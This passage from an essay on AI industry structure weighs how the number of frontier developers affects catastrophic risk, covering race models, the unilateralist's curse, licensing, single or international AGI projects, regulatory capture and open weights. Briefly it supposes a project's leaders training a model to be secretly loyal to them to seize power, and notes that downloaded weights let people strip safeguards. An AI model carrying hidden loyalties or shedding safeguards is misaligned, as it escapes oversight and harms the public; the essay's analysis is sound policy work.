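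If developers share a flawed method, a year without failures becomes more likely, but the bad years get worse. In the third row, 50 developers still have one failure a year on average, but all 50 fail together about once every 50 years.

There is some evidence that different companies' models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong answers to each question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

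*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that such results depend on how a researcher defines independence, since some questions are hard for every model. Wrong exam answers are also only indirect evidence about safety failures. Amodei provides more direct evidence, saying that incidents similar to the Hugging Face hack, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

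The fourth row assumes that small developers can do much less harm, so 45 of them add only about four percentage points to the risk. That assumption is less plausible if followers can soon build models as dangerous as today's newest ones.

The risk each developer poses may also depend on how many there are. Fifty developers would be no riskier than five if each were ten times safer, but in most of the race models described earlier, developers become less careful as their number grows.

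*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Going faster improves a developer's chance of winning the market but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe would ruin every developer, but each considers only the harm to itself from the danger it adds. In Gan's illustrative version, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan assumes that the number of developers doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given speed, so the increase comes entirely from faster racing. If each new developer instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, developers may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises.

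Gan chose the 75% to match someone else's scenario, so these percentages are useful for comparing policies but aren't forecasts. Going from three developers to two reduces the risk from 75% to 53%. Keeping all three and making them follow the best common speed limit reduces it to 6%, but would stretch the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. A limit that could add no more than a year would reduce the risk to only 47%, slightly better than removing one developer.

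*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, so consolidation can help in some circumstances. However, *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can also make firms wait to release, because they can learn from their rivals' early releases. Firms are more likely to release too soon when their technologies are more alike.

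### Weakest links and best shots

Some outcomes depend on everyone's combined effort, but others depend on a single participant. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes two cases of the second kind. In a weakest-link problem, the lowest contribution decides the result. If each resident of an island builds part of a sea wall, the sea comes in over the lowest part. In a best-shot problem, the highest contribution decides the result, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and only one has to hit.

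Preventing the release of dangerous open-weight models is a weakest-link problem. If 49 developers hold back a model that could help someone build a biological weapon and the 50th publishes one, anyone can download it. Defensive research is closer to a best-shot problem, because if one developer discovers how to detect a deceptive model and publishes the method, all of them can use it. Adding developers therefore raises the chance of a useful discovery as well as the chance of a dangerous release. If each developer has an independent 10% chance a year of making such a discovery, the chance that at least one does is 41% with 5 developers and over 99% with 50.

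This example favours large industries, because each of 50 small teams would probably have a worse chance than each of five large ones. A defence also has to reach the people who need it, which can be another weakest-link problem. For instance, a fix for a software flaw protects only the organisations that install it.

The incentives differ too. Hirshleifer showed that people tend to contribute too little in both weakest-link and best-shot problems, but that the shortfall is smaller in weakest-link ones. Nobody else can make up for a gap in your part of the wall, but you can wait for someone else to make a discovery. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this pattern in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

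A crowded industry might therefore neglect defensive research, which is a reason for governments or a joint fund to pay for it. Hirshleifer's result is less reassuring about releases, because a developer that doesn't believe in the danger, or expects others to suffer the harm, has little reason to take precautions. Large groups can also fail at weakest-link problems because their members don't trust each other, as the earlier experiment with groups of 14 to 16 found.

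### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful release can happen even if every developer wants only what is best for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

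In their model, any of several people can take an action without the others' consent. The action has the same true value whoever takes it, but nobody knows that value. Each person estimates it with a random error, independent of everyone else's, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The estimates are right on average, and nobody is selfish.

Suppose that publishing a certain model has a true value of −1, so it would do more harm than good. Each developer estimates this value independently, with a normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. A developer publishes only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which has a 16% chance. The chance that at least one of n developers publishes is 1 − 0.84ⁿ, or about 50% with four developers and 97% with twenty. The chance rises because it takes only one developer to publish the model, and a larger group is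 more likely to include one optimistic enough to do so.

Real developers see much of the same evidence, so their errors are probably correlated, which weakens the effect. But they profit from releasing models, which may make them overestimate the benefits.

None of the remedies Bostrom and colleagues propose requires fewer developers. Developers could share their evidence, require a higher estimated value for a release before acting alone, or follow a law or a majority vote. With five developers in the example, the chance of a harmful release is 58% if each decides alone and 3% if they vote. A regulator that approves releases would also take the decision away from the most optimistic developer.

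Requiring everyone's consent would create the opposite problem. If publishing a model had a true value of +1, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of five developers would wrongly block it. Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge that some people who defied their peers may have done a lot of good, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. An AI company employee who exposes a hidden danger could be in a similar position.

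### Proposals to limit the number of developers

Licensing limits who may build or release the most capable models. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, proposes compulsory outside tests for models above a compute threshold, covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, subject to protections against political favouritism. This would exclude developers that couldn't pass or afford the tests, without capping the number of developers. It would also directly address the weakest-link problem, because a regulator could stop one dangerous release without closing any company.

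That same month, without a licensing law, the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic then disabled both for everyone. The government lifted the controls about two weeks later. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) calls this a licensing system that officials deny having, with opaque rules that they seem to make up as they go. *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (Axios, 2026) points out that the US still has no clear answer about who should make such decisions or on what evidence. A published licensing law could specify both.

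Mergers would reduce the number of developers more directly. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and help it. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all the useful mental work people can. A merged developer would have one less rival and could use some of its lead time to work on safety. But the cost of building a model of a given ability keeps falling, so new developers could replace those that merged unless something else kept them out.

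Some people want a single national project. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. The commission wanted to win a race, not to prevent accidents. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculate that such a project could bring forward the growth of training compute by two years. That could give the US a larger lead and more time to be careful later, but it could bring the dangers sooner.

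*An international project to develop AGI*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a version run by several governments. The US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found it, and other countries could join. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved them. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and split the encrypted model weights among the founders. Each founder would also have access to a switch that could shut down the project's data centres.

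A monopoly would let the project slow down at the most dangerous point, and sharing control would make it harder for one country to dominate the world. But with 52% of the votes, the US could make ordinary decisions alone and block major ones, which need two-thirds. The compute limit is also ten times California's threshold, so it might miss even more frontier models than California's does, though the project could lower it. The proposal's author only tentatively supports the idea and has become more hesitant since first proposing it.

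Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that centralising Western AGI development in one project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but describes the overall effect as very uncertain. A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but China might respond by speeding up. It would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but spies would also try harder to get in.

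### Regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. A few firms with a lot to gain organise more easily than millions of people who each lose a little. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which hadn't allowed any new major airlines since it was created in 1938. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public.

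Critics accuse leading AI companies of wanting the same protection. *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, argues that only rich companies could afford the tests Amodei proposes and that a ten-person start-up couldn't cope with complicated rules. OpenAI's proposed framework offers some evidence for the accusation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that it explained how to override state laws in much more detail than how to test models or choose assessors.

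The best reply to the accusation that large companies support safety rules to hold back smaller competitors is that a ten-person start-up is unlikely to train a model above the threshold where the rules apply. According to an article in Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly asked for rules that spare small companies behind the frontier. Meta, one of the richest developers, opposes reviews before release, so not all large companies expect to gain from them. The accusation is more convincing for open-weight developers, because a ban on releasing weights could destroy their business while helping companies that sell access to their models.

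Whether a rule protects leading developers depends more on its details than on its supporters' motives. Publicly funding shared tests would help newcomers, while issuing a fixed number of licences would hinder them and give the licence holders a strong reason to defend the limit after the danger had passed.

A smaller industry could also make regulatory capture worse, because a few companies can lobby together more easily and the regulator's staff have fewer other places to look for work. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a similar worry about embedded evaluators, who may earn much less than the employees beside them and hope to join the company. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. Karpf argues for oversight that governments require and enforce, not for less oversight.

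### Concentration of power and uncorrected mistakes

Even the heads of leading developers worry about how much power they have. Amodei told an interviewer he was at least somewhat uncomfortable that power was concentrating "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). A single project would have far more power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI improved quickly enough, the first project to build AGI could in practice become a world government.

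Forethought's comparison of one project with several explains why a single project could help someone seize power. Its leaders could keep the most capable models for themselves, since no competitor would force them to sell access. They could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and fewer outside experts would be able to notice. Nobody has seized a country this way, so the argument is theoretical. But the June 2026 export controls show that a government can quickly restrict a leading model, and it would have even more control if there were only one.

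Supporters of a single project can reply that its founders could limit its powers, publish its risk assessments and let competing companies adapt and sell its models. These safeguards would help, but the project's leaders might be able to remove them later, whereas a rival developer is harder to remove. Having several developers doesn't guarantee a balance of power either, since one could pull so far ahead that the others no longer mattered.

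A single project would also have no other developer with comparable models to notice its mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models in 2025 because both had the expertise and neither worked for the other. This benefit is limited because different models tend to make similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading another's answers tends to overrate less accurate models, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. A tenth developer using much the same methods would therefore add little to these checks. A single project could set up rival teams to check each other, but they would still answer to the same leaders.

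### Dependence on a few suppliers

The June 2026 controls were a warning to countries without frontier developers. The ban applied to foreigners inside and outside the US, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic's response cut off American customers too. Kahn reports that the episode persuaded many potential customers, especially in Europe, that they needed alternatives to American models. Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, warns that one company's policy or one government's decision could suddenly cut a country off from vital systems. Gomez benefits from this worry because he sells models that customers can run themselves, but the events support it.

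More American developers wouldn't solve the problem, because the same government could restrict them all. Other countries need suppliers under different governments, or models they can run on their own computers. The Austrian think tank oiip argues that countries without frontier developers keep access to advanced AI mainly because open models catch up within months. But Kahn notes that the most capable open models were Chinese, which gives Western businesses other political worries.

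An international project could guarantee access to its models by treaty. In Forethought's version, countries outside the project could buy access if they followed the compute limit and didn't attack members. A treaty would offer more protection than a company's terms of service, but those countries would still depend on the project's members to keep their promise.

### Open-weight models and outside research

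Limits on the number of developers would probably affect open-weight models first, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. But these models are also very useful to outside researchers. Kim and colleagues studied 349 open models as well as the 71 in their smaller comparison. The open models' technical details were public, so the researchers could show that models with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than models with different designs, other things being equal. Such details often weren't available for closed models.

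Openness could also slow a race. In Gan's model, if every developer immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that the best common speed limit would set. Gan cautions that real developers publish late, keep some research private and also inform foreign rivals. Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal all the research behind it, so the result doesn't show that today's open-weight releases slow developers down.

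The main argument against open weights is that people can remove the safeguards. A company that sells access can screen requests with a second model, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without that screen. In July 2026, Kahn saw no sign that Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 could carry out complex hacks, as Mythos could, but expected some open model to be able to within months.

Researchers don't always need the newest weights. A developer could publish older models once tests had found them safe enough, and let approved researchers study newer ones on its own computers. This would preserve much of the research value without irreversibly releasing the newest weights. The developer could still refuse access to its critics, but a public body could choose the researchers instead.
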